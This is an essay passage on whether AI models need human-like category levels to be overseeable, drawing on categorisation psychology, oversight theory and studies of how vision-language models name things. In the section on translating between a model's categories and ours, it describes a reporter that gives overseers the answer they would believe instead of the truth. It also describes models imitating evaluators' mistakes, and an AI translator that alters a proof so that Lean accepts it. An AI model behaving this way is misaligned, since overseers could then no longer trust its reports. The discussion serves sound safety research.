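Practice with species names helped much more, and the benefit carried over to new photographs of the same birds. It also carried over to wading birds the students had never studied, but the small difference for unfamiliar owls was not statistically reliable. The students saw both families equally often, so seeing the birds alone does not explain the benefit.

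Tanaka and colleagues call the family names basic-level names, although the basic level for Rosch's students was "bird", one step broader than "owl". The experiment is therefore best read as a comparison of practice at a finer and a coarser level. It also did not reproduce the full downward shift. Students in the experiment took 447 milliseconds longer to verify a species name than a family name on the second day, and still took 82 milliseconds longer on the sixth.

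This makes it hard for a developer to design for the preferred level, because the model's labels may change that level. A ranger who spends a season confirming the label "owl" will probably learn less about owls than one who confirms "barn owl" and "boreal owl" on the same pictures. After a few years, the two rangers might well prefer different levels.

### Itza' Maya and US students

In *Conceptual organization*, Medin and Waxman discuss several possible reasons why the students Rosch tested treated "tree" and "fish" as basic, while Berlin's work pointed to "oak" and "trout". One is that the students knew too little about nature, as Rosch and colleagues already suspected. Another is that the farming peoples anthropologists usually study may live among more species, as people in a Central American rainforest do, and so need finer distinctions. The difference may also come from the methods,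 because Berlin relied heavily on the names people use, while Rosch focused more on perception.

Fieldwork on naming fits the first two explanations. Tanaka and Taylor cite reports that the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico usually identify common plants and animals at the level of "oak", and that their children learn names at this level before broader ones. But if greater knowledge alone explained this, American experts should clearly prefer the narrower level too.

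Proffitt (1997), in *Expertise Effects on the Biological Basic Level*, tested tree experts, experienced birdwatchers and undergraduates. She used another of Rosch's tasks, which measures how much being given a broad, middle or narrow name beforehand helps people detect a briefly shown, obscured picture. For non-biological things, the results largely matched Rosch's. For living things, no level met the criteria for a basic level. Proffitt's one-page report gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether there was no preferred level or the test was too weak to find one. Still, the result casts doubt on the premise for living things, the kind of thing the ranger has to check.

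The most extensive comparison comes from the psychologist Douglas Medin, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their colleagues. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran describe it as a project on how people of different ages and cultures think about nature. Much of the work was with the Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the Guatemalan rainforest and know its plants and animals very well. The researchers compared them with students at American universities, most of whom knew little about nature.

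Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, looked for the broadest category to which each group would confidently extend a fact. A student might read that all trout have a certain enzyme and then rate, from 1 to 9, how likely it was that all fish have it. The Itza' answered similar questions about local species and unfamiliar diseases. If "fish" were the students' preferred level for this purpose, they should have generalized confidently from trout to all fish and become doubtful only when asked about all animals.

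Instead, both groups became doubtful one step earlier. They readily generalized from one kind of trout or oak to all trout or all oaks, but much less readily to all fish or all trees. The first experiment in *Does rank have its privilege?* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) included only 15 Itza', aged 54 to 80. But Atran, Estin and colleagues found that people who grew up in Michigan favored the same level as the Itza'.

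Coley and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing what people know from what they expect. Rosch's tests mostly drew on knowledge, and the students knew more about trees in general than about oaks. But they had also learned from English that a red oak is a kind of oak, and that oaks have a short name of their own. This may be enough for people to expect oaks to have important things in common, even if they could not recognize one. The Itza' have the same expectation and probably the knowledge to support it, though the researchers had not tested them on Rosch's tasks. Coley and colleagues conclude that it is an oversimplification to say that cultures differ in where a single basic level lies.

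The students' results may be a bigger problem for premise 1 than any difference between cultures, because the same kind of person preferred "tree" when listing features and "oak" when making predictions. A ranger might likewise think "bird" when checking a photograph and "owl" when deciding whether a disease is likely to spread. A model trained to match the level used for one of these tasks would use the wrong level for the other.

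People can also agree on a level but differ over which members of its categories are the best examples. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each one was. The two groups gave different patterns of ratings, and neither group's ratings depended on how similar a tree was to the others.

Occupation also affects how people reason from their categories. Coley and colleagues told Michigan students that wolves and deer had one disease while wolves and coyotes had another, and asked which disease all the other mammals on an island would have. In problems like this, the students chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time. The Itza' did so only 35% of the time, usually giving ecological reasons. One woman thought a disease of rats and mice would spread further than one of tapirs and squirrels,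 because rats and mice live close enough together to infect each other, while tapirs and squirrels had probably caught theirs from something like a bat bite.

American tree experts differed among themselves just as much, so culture may not be the only explanation. All had worked with trees for at least ten years. Taxonomists, who mostly do research, consulting and teaching, chose the more varied pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and parks maintenance workers only 27%. The maintenance workers expected a disease of two birches to spread further than a disease of a pine and a willow, often because they thought birches get sick easily and grow all over the city. The groups also differed in education, so their jobs may not be the only cause. But knowing a lot about trees did not lead them all to reason from the same categories.

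### Categories made for a purpose

People often group things of different kinds, whereas the comparisons above cover only how finely people sort things by kind. Someone whose house is on fire may suddenly see children, pets and family photographs as one category, things to save. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) used the term "ad hoc" for categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as things to sell at a garage sale.

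Goal-derived categories group things by their relevance to a goal rather than by the clusters of features that make birds or chairs stand out. A child and a photograph album can both belong to the category of things worth saving, though they have little else in common. Category utility would usually be low here, because knowing that a thing is worth saving reveals little about its other features. When people pursue the same goal often, the category can become permanent and even get its own word, as with "food". Psychologists use the term "goal-derived" for both the temporary and the permanent categories.

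The best example of a goal-derived category is usually the one that serves the goal best, rather than the most average one. For someone on a diet, the ideal food has no calories, even though almost all foods have some.

The ranger has purposes like this too. On some mornings the most useful category might be "animals that need a vet", including a limping doe, a fox with mange and a heron caught in fishing line. This category and the model's species labels are cross-cutting, meaning that neither set of categories is a finer division of the other. Some deer need a vet but most do not, and some of the animals that need one are not deer. A developer could make the labels as broad as "animal" or as narrow as "roe deer fawn" without producing the category the ranger wants.

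The basic level is still useful. Barsalou found that ad hoc categories, which people construct when they need them, were much less well established in memory than common ones such as "fruit". People can easily go back to basic-level names such as "fox" afterwards. But when an overseer has a specific purpose, the categories that matter may not be at any level of the usual taxonomy.

### Whose level counts

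Suppose a hospital uses a model to find signs of disease in chest X-rays. A radiologist checks its reports, a patient reads them, and a regulator decides whether hospitals may keep using it. The radiologist probably distinguishes several kinds of lung spots at a glance, while the patient may just want to know whether there is a tumor. The regulator may care most about a category such as "cancers missed in patients under forty", which combines a kind of error with a kind of patient. The studies above didn't test these groups, but their findings on birds, dogs and trees give good reason to expect the three to prefer different levels, so there is no single "human level" to target.

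Premise 1 is more defensible if it is limited to people with similar knowledge who are doing similar work, since they do seem to have a fairly stable preference. The bird experts who took the test online in 2014 were fastest to confirm "dog", as the bird experts in 1991 had been. So a developer could aim for the level that a particular group of overseers prefers for a particular job. The developer would first have to choose the group, which is partly a decision about responsibility. If the hospital relies on the radiologist to catch errors, the radiologist's preferred level should probably come first, even though there are far more patients.

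One model can sometimes serve several groups. Experts seem to keep the original basic level, so they can still understand the broader names other people use. A report could give the radiologist the exact finding and the patient a broader name that includes it. Changing the level may not require new training, since *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that models use basic-level names less often when prompted to act as experts.

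This works only if the finer categories fit inside the coarser ones. It would be of little help to the regulator, because the name of a spot on an X-ray, however fine or coarse, doesn't include two other things the regulator needs to know: the patient's age and whether the patient later turned out to have cancer.

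## When a mismatch in categories hides something from an overseer

The regulator in the hospital example could not get the category they needed from the model's labels, however fine or coarse those labels were. Whether overseers lose something when a model's categories differ from their own depends partly on how the two sets fit together, though the second premise is that they always do. A small calculation shows how the fit matters.

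### Finer, coarser and cross-cutting categories

A partition is a set of categories that puts every item into exactly one category. One partition is a refinement of another if each of its categories lies wholly inside one category of the other, and the broader partition is a coarsening of the finer one. For example, a division into species is a refinement of the ranger's division into "deer", "fox" and "bird". Dividing animals by whether they need a vet is cross-cutting, since that division is neither finer nor coarser than the division into species.

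Suppose there are eight photographs, four of deer and four of foxes, and a colleague picks one at random. The ranger sees only the model's label for it and has to work out whether it shows a deer or a fox. We can measure the ranger's remaining doubt in bits. One bit is the doubt between two equally likely possibilities, and zero bits means certainty. If a label leaves a probability p that the photograph shows a deer, the doubt is

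H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The table gives the average doubt for four possible models. The last column instead gives the doubt about the correct label for someone who knows only whether the animal is a deer or a fox.

| The model's categories | Doubt about deer or fox, given the label | Doubt about the label, given deer or fox |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of four: deer, foxes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
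| Four pairs: roe deer, red deer, adult foxes, fox cubs | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One group of eight: mammals | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two groups of four: day and night pictures, each with two deer and two foxes | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The model with four pairs has twice as many categories as the ranger, yet the ranger can always work out the right category from its label, because every roe deer is a deer. The day-and-night model has as many categories as the ranger, and they are the same size, but its label doesn't help at all. Equal granularity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for translation, which depends on whether each of the model's categories falls entirely on one side of the ranger's boundary. A category can also mix deer and foxes unevenly. If the night pictures showed three deer and one fox, and the day pictures one deer and three foxes, the label would leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty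 about which animal a picture shows.

The last column shows why the ranger tends to miss a wrong species label on a doe, since the label still translates correctly into "deer". A refinement hides nothing about the ranger's own categories, but it can contain mistakes that those categories are too coarse to reveal. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether anyone needs to know the species.

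The calculation also assumes that the ranger already knows what each label covers. In practice, someone has to learn this from examples, and 4,000 types require at least 4,000 examples. A translation that works on those examples may fail on unfamiliar pictures. Translating also takes attention. The ranger can have a program look up the labels with almost no effort, but an overseer who wants to examine a model's internal representation usually has no lookup table.

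### When people have to learn the translation

*Eliciting latent knowledge* by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) is an influential analysis of how such a translation could go wrong. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after certain actions by the system. After some actions, a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predictor's internal calculations would reflect the theft, but the video it forecasts would look normal. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using these calculations.

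The translation could be very simple. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter only has to find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. The predictor's categories are far finer subdivisions of ours, so this is a large-scale version of the four pairs.

The reporter is hard to train because people can only give it correct answers for cases they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and people can't provide reliable training answers for those cases.

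Christiano and colleagues considered training the reporter to be as simple as possible. This might favor a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning. But the translation becomes more complicated as the predictor's description moves further from ours. For example, a predictor might describe a room in terms of molecules, atoms or physical fields, while we want to know how many people are in it. With enough levels of description between the two, imitating a person could become the simpler solution.

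Even a perfect refinement of our categories can cause trouble if it is so fine that training favors the wrong reporter, which is an argument for keeping a model's granularity fairly close to ours. However, Christiano and colleagues do not consider the example very realistic. They look for any plausible way a training strategy could fail, however unlikely. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the model's categories are neither higher nor lower than ours. They call the problem of matching the model's description of the world to ours "ontology identification", and they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

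A comment on a later post, *Implications of automated ontology identification*, explains why more easy examples would not solve the problem. Two situations can have the same labeled easy cases but different correct answers to a hard one. Suppose every labeled picture of a deer fits both "member of the deer family" and "slender animal with hooves". If an antelope escapes from a zoo into the reserve, the two rules give different answers, and the examples don't show which rule the ranger meant. The commenter concludes that a safe translator must answer "no" in such cases, so it can't answer every question correctly.

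Shared categories would not remove the whole problem either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the developers and the model describe the world with the same set of variables, which rules out a mismatch. In one example, engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct. The model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineers would think of it. These predictions match on code that the engineers judge correctly, but differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineers to notice.

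Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators would make mistakes anywhere outside training, feedback on a model's behavior alone can't guarantee that the model is honest, even if all the feedback during training is correct. If the evaluators' mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model will imitate them. The first result rules out only a guarantee, so such training may still often work. But it means a model could use "deer" and "fox" exactly as the ranger does and still give the answer the ranger would believe instead of the true one.

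### Concepts before values

A mismatch could also do harm earlier, when a model learns what people want. Rane and colleagues argue for putting concepts before values, partly because people can use the same word for different things. For example, Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists both talked about "motion", but the Aristotelians wanted to explain changes of quality, while the Newtonians wanted to explain the paths of projectiles. Neither group could judge the other's claims by its own standards.

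They also use a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an attached part of a rabbit, and pointing at more rabbits will not show which. The same ambiguity arises with AI models. For instance, one image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures.

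Such cases support the premise when category boundaries differ, but they provide little evidence about category levels. Merging the classifier's labels into "animal" would only hide its mistake, and splitting them further would not correct it.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formulates the argument mathematically using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. These methods usually assume that people know how their surroundings work. If someone stands in a bike lane without knowing what it is, a program that makes this assumption might infer that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

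In the standard method, the program observes a path ζ and estimates the rewards R, meaning how much the person values each outcome:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

The extended method also estimates T̃, the person's own, possibly simplified, picture of how the surroundings work:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

The program can now explain a strange path by either unusual wishes or a missing concept. Drawing on earlier work, the researchers also give a limit on how far apart the two methods can end up in how well they perform the actual task:

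gap ≤ γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖

Here |R|max is the largest reward, and the last factor measures how much the person's picture T̃ differs from the actual surroundings T. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and when γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. So a small misunderstanding can lead to a very large error when long-term consequences matter, although the formula gives the worst case, not the typical one.

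To test whether the error occurs in practice, Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three mazes, each with a pink and a yellow goal. Some wall squares were passable shortcuts, which some walkers didn't notice. One walker preferred the pink goal but reached it in only one maze, because the other two required shortcuts the walker hadn't noticed. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the extended method correctly inferred pink.

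The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70% correctly inferred the walker's preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People's judgments correlated more closely with those of the extended method (0.97) than with those of the standard one (0.76), but with only four cases to compare.

The extended method succeeded while still distinguishing shortcuts from walls, and it allowed for the possibility that the walker did not distinguish them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving models knowledge of human categories than for limiting them to those categories. It also tested how well a program models people, not whether people can understand the program, which is what oversight requires.

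Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, come closer to testing whether models benefit from representing the world as people do. They measured representational alignment, which is how closely a model and people agree on which things are similar. In their motivating example, a household robot steals candy and its owner objects. If the robot treats stealing candy as similar to other harmful acts, it can avoid those too without trying each one.

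In the experiment, people rated 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on how moral they were and how similar they were to each other. The researchers also got similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models and gave each model's scores to a simple learning program. The program made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, with feedback based on the moral ratings. It then chose among the other 25 without further learning.

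Programs with more human-like similarity scores chose more moral actions on average and fewer immoral ones. Average ratings followed the same pattern for most of ten other judgments, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, for which human-like scores made no statistically reliable difference on new actions. The researchers suspect this is because the difficulty of an action varies so much from person to person. In a control test, where the program had to learn the length of each description, human similarity scores were not the best guide.

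In earlier simulations, Wynn and colleagues had deliberately corrupted the similarity scores. Programs with badly corrupted scores did worse than a baseline method that did not use similarity. However, the uncorrupted scores came directly from the simulated moral ratings, which made it easy for them to help.

The experiments support the idea that human-like representations help a model learn values, though the researchers call such representations "helpful (although not sufficient)". But the actions came from one category of a moral dataset, and all the raters were English-speaking US internet users. The similarity scores didn't distinguish category levels, so the results give no reason to prefer "deer" to "roe deer". Nobody had to find a model's mistakes either, so the evidence for premise 2 is indirect.

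### Dangerous differences within a basic category

Sometimes an overseer is better off if the model's categories are finer than their own. The death cap, a mushroom that can be deadly to eat, looks like some edible species, and most people would call all of them "mushrooms". A model that used only that word would match people's usual category level but hide the distinction they most need. "Safe to eat" and "deadly" are goal-derived categories, and the basic-level category "mushroom" includes members of both.

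Similarly, Rane and colleagues point out that people who don't distinguish a bike lane from the sidewalk may stand where a bicycle will hit them. A pedestrian navigation aid that used the same simplified category could not warn them.

These cases also show a weakness in measuring mismatches in bits. Suppose one mushroom in a hundred is deadly. The label "mushroom" leaves about 0.08 bits of doubt about whether a particular one is safe, far less than the full bit in the deer example. Bits measure people's average uncertainty, not the consequences of a wrong guess. A developer who chose categories only to minimize this doubt might well drop the distinction between safe and deadly mushrooms.

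Finer labels alone do not make people safe. If the model mistakes a death cap for an edible species, most people can't spot the error, and the precise name may give them false confidence. Someone who reads only "mushroom" might leave it alone. A warning in familiar words, such as "has a deadly look-alike", would probably help more, because people can act on it without knowing either species.

### Checking results without shared concepts

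Mathematics offers a clearer case of people checking a model's work without sharing its concepts. In October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which one must decide whether n variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that a certain kind of formula comes out true. It stated that every method of solving the puzzle takes at least 2^(cn) time for some fixed c greater than zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

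The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that such a check goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The check doesn't depend on why the prover chose a step or what idea the step expresses, and people can rely on the result without knowing either. Two days after the release, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

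Human understanding came separately. Other researchers had already posted proofs that focused on simplicity, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another simpler proof a month later. Even a person can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls working through a difficult proof as a graduate student until he felt he had checked every step. He "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

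According to Hales, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, which AI generated in 11 days. The proof refutes the strong claim that people can't properly oversee a model unless it shares their categories, and it does so even for results too large for anyone to read.

One objection is that people who accept such a proof haven't really checked anything. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) argues that believing a result because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but trust in Lean is much narrower than trust in the model. Lean uses the same checker for every theorem, and many people can examine that checker, whereas each new proof from a model may contain new mistakes.

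People still have to share the concepts in the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version also allows zero, which makes it false because 0ⁿ + 0ⁿ = 0ⁿ. Lean would reject any proof of it, so someone would notice. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to catch, because Lean will accept its proof.

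OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 included 290 papers with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one paper, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary in the text. Even an expert may find a statement hard to check. For example, a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, relies on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions.

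The written explanation of a proof can also differ from what the computer checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to get a version that Lean accepts. The theorem is then proved, but the check doesn't show whether the written argument is sound. Readers who want to learn from the argument would have to compare the two versions themselves.

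Lean users are trying to limit how much people must read. In a thread in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant proposed that people read only a short statement and its definitions, and that everything else be checked automatically. The model could then use any concepts in the proof, as long as the statement used the overseers' concepts. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, these are specialists' concepts, such as "formula" and "running time".

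This kind of checking requires an exact statement and a reliable test that does not depend on the model. The ranger rarely has either. A DNA test of hair caught on a fence could show whether an animal was a roe deer or a red deer, even if nobody understood how the model told them apart. But most animals in the photographs leave no hair, so the ranger usually has to compare the label with the picture, and can catch only the mistakes that are visible using the ranger's own categories.

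## Which level models use without special training

A mismatch between the ranger's categories and a model's matters only if models divide the world differently from people. According to premise 3, models do not already share the human level. The easiest test is to look at the words a model uses when nobody has told it how detailed to be.

### Two opposed predictions

Suppose the ranger shows a general vision-language model a picture of a roe deer and asks what it is. The model might answer "deer" because the world divides into much the same categories for people and models. Or it might answer "roe deer" because it has learned from more field guides than any ranger, and experts tend to use specific names.

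In AI safety, the natural abstraction hypothesis is the idea that people and machines will arrive at the same categories. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far from it. To predict where a deer will graze tomorrow, it helps to know that it is a deer, but not where each of its hairs is. Wentworth proposes that people's concepts summarize the information that does matter at a distance, and that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same concepts.

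The natural abstraction hypothesis does not predict a particular level. According to a reply that seems to be Wentworth's, in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, abstractions can be finer or coarser, such as one notion of snow or seventeen, as long as each notion is clearly distinct from the others. "Deer" and "roe deer" could therefore both be natural. One commenter doubted that there is a single natural set of concepts, since cultures and academic fields come up with different ones. The same commenter gave a simpler reason to expect models to share human categories. A model that learns from pictures with English captions has to learn English speakers' categories to predict the captions.

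In a related paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that as vision models and language models get larger, their internal representations become more alike in which things are close together and which are far apart. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are approaching one shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

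In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual scores exaggerate this trend. They gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared how the models arranged the same items. Scores that compare the whole arrangement come out above zero even for unrelated models, and the error grows with how many numbers a model uses to represent each item. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so larger models have more chances of a lucky match.

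To correct for both problems, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and recalculated the score each time. If s is the real score, τ is a value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 shrinks to 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

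After this correction, agreement about the whole arrangement no longer rose systematically with model size. For one common measure, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The researchers also measured agreement about close neighbors by listing each item's ten nearest neighbors in both models and counting how many appeared on both lists. Unrelated models would share only about 1% of them. For this measure, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

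Researchers still disagree about whether models are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting for the best layer match can itself remove the trend, so models' overall arrangements might still be converging. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose internal values are random, resembled each other more than trained ones did, so some of the similarity comes from their shared design rather than from anything they learned about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar internal structure would not prove that models represent the same reality.

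Even full convergence would not answer the ranger's question. Two models could both place a roe deer closest to other roe deer, then red deer, then cattle, but this order doesn't determine where one category should end and the next begin.

Research on experts leads to the opposite prediction. Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers usually named birds by species, so a model that knew every subject as well as they knew birds should use narrow names everywhere. But the birdwatchers were as quick to confirm "bird" as the species. An expert on everything might therefore still answer "deer" if most people asking want no more detail. Models also learn from a great deal of text by non-experts, who mostly write "deer".

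### What two models call things

*Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, by Sawyer, Roberts and Moore, directly tests which category level models use when they name things. The researchers took 50 pictures from each of 565 categories in Ecoset, an image set organized by common nouns. They asked two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, to describe the main subject of each picture "in minimal words". Without this request, the models often wrote long descriptions that mixed levels, such as "passenger plane" in one sentence and "plane" in the next. An answer counted as basic if it contained the name of the picture's Ecoset category.

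In a second round, the model had to give the word for an expert on the pictured subject, state that it was one, and then describe the subject as that expert. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the basic name. It also gives z-scores, which measure how far the drop in that percentage exceeds what chance would usually produce.

| | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.3 | 52.3 |
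| Expert prompt | 54.4 | 49.2 |
| z-score as published | 77 | 17 |
| z-score recalculated from the counts | 14.0 | 7.3 |

The published z-scores do not follow from the published counts. For two rounds of n answers each, the formula is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions and p is their average. For Llama, this is 0.0584 divided by 0.00416, or about 14. Anything above 2 is usually enough to rule out chance, so the drop itself is not in doubt. The formula does treat every answer as independent, though, while the 50 pictures of one category probably tend to succeed or fail together. The real evidence is therefore likely to be weaker than even the corrected scores suggest.

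The percentages are harder to interpret, because the most common of three levels can have much less than half of the total, for instance 40% against 30% and 30%. A model that answers in its own words also isn't choosing among three fixed options. Sawyer and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a sign of a human-like preference, because the basic level is the one people use most. Molmo fell below that threshold when it dropped from 52% to 49%, but this doesn't mean that it had a preference for the basic level and lost it.

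The word matching can also miscount answers in both directions. It would count "police dog" as basic because it contains "dog", and it would miss a reasonable synonym of the category name. The researchers describe the remaining answers as broader or narrower names, but some must be synonyms or mistakes. Rosch's students used basic names 99% of the time, but because of these problems, nobody can tell how much of the gap between the students and the models is a difference in preference.

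The drop under the expert prompt may have nothing to do with expertise. The researchers cut off every answer after 30 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and under the expert prompt the models use some of these to introduce themselves. In the researchers' example, Llama or Molmo introduces itself twice as a "Marinier" before describing a picture of an anchor, and "anchor" is the fifteenth word. With a longer introduction, an answer might end before it reached the object's name. The study also did not count narrower names separately, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models switched to them.

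The results for living things add to this doubt. Human experts' shift toward more specific names is best known from birds and dogs. But according to the published counts, the expert prompt lowered Llama's use of basic names by only 3 percentage points for living things, compared with 7 for everything else. Molmo's use fell by 5 points for living things and 2 for everything else. If the prompt made the models behave like human experts, we would expect a more consistent pattern.

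### Expert personas and vague answers

An earlier study, Leong and Lake's *Prompting invokes expert-like downward shifts in multimodal models' conceptual hierarchies* (2024), gives somewhat better evidence that a prompt can change the level. Leong and Lake asked GPT-4V and LLaVA, two models now long out of date, to name objects. They used the system prompt, a set of background instructions, to give each model the role of an expert. GPT-4V then used narrower names within its assigned specialty, but LLaVA did not.

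In the role of a bird expert, GPT-4V also used more basic-level names for dogs than it did with no role, which Leong and Lake had not predicted. They conclude that the model's default behavior was somewhere between that of a novice and an expert, and that a prompt could make it act as if it knew more or less. If newer models work the same way, the ranger could get either "deer" or "roe deer" from the same model, depending on its instructions.

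Measuring the level properly takes more than word matching. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision–Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) places each answer in a taxonomy and compares its path from the top with the path of the correct name. For the ranger's picture, the correct path might be animal, mammal, deer, roe deer. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct. Hierarchical recall is the share of the correct path that the answer covers, so it falls when an answer is too vague.

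| Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Red deer | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Roe deer | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An ordinary accuracy score would count the first three answers as equally wrong. These measures distinguish "deer", which is true but incomplete, from "red deer", which is false.

Matching free-text answers to the taxonomy is difficult. The researchers placed 416 answers about plants and animals by hand and compared several automatic methods. Searching each answer for a category name found the right place 24% of the time, and the best method found it 47% of the time. Species names are probably harder to match than Ecoset's everyday nouns, but these results are another reason to distrust a simple word count.

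The researchers then asked eight models "What species is this?" about thousands of pictures. LLaVA had the fewest exact matches but high precision, because it gave correct names that were too broad. GPT-4 gave narrower names and was wrong more often than the most precise model. When the prompt asked for more specific answers, most of the models that changed their answers became more specific but made more mistakes. GPT-4 became more specific and made fewer mistakes, while LLaVA hardly changed.

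A model may therefore use a broad name because it can't reliably tell the narrower categories apart. This weakens the prediction from expertise, which assumes that models know every subject in depth. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash, with questions about birds and other species at several levels of detail. Every model became less accurate as the categories got finer, and at the finest level the models had trouble with closely related species. The latest models may do better, but even a recent general model can have uneven expertise.

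### What models have learned about other levels

Human experts know a lot about the narrower categories in their field. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues tested whether language models do too. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds within 187 basic-level categories, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses, and gave eight models the same task.

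The models' lists differed a lot from people's. Even the best model's top five kinds included only about a quarter of the five that came most readily to people. Some differences were harmless, like listing beagles where people listed dachshunds. But many of the models' entries never appeared in a large collection of Italian text. The largest model, a version of Llama, invented a "white Scotch fir" by following the pattern of real names like "red fir". It also listed geraniums with rosemary leaves. But it named 26 real kinds of orchid, while people named only five.

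In another test, the models were given up to ten of the kinds people had listed and had to pick the category they belonged to. They chose correctly among 187 basic-level names 84% to 98% of the time, but among 12 superordinate names 38% to 64% of the time, even though guessing would succeed more often with the shorter list. This gap may overstate the basic level's advantage because, as Pedrotti and colleagues point out, many narrow names contain the basic one. The Italian for "Christmas tree", for example, is literally "Christmas fir", which includes the answer. Texts also probably connect narrow names with basic ones more often than with superordinate ones.

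Models can nevertheless use the broader levels when a question requires them. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. The pairs included close relatives of the Llama and Molmo models in Sawyer's study. Each model read a description of a scene, such as a dog on a yellow surfboard, and answered questions that used broader words for what was in it. To get credit, it had to say that the scene contained a mammal and reject four wrong alternatives, such as fruit.

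Most of the vision-language models did better than their text-only counterparts, although the task involved no pictures. But when asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The two models in each pair also arranged words internally in almost the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on pictures helps a model use what it has learned about categories but does not change that knowledge much.

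A model that calls a picture "dog" has usually also learned that dogs are mammals. Its choice of name reflects what it treats as a suitable answer, not the limits of what it has learned.

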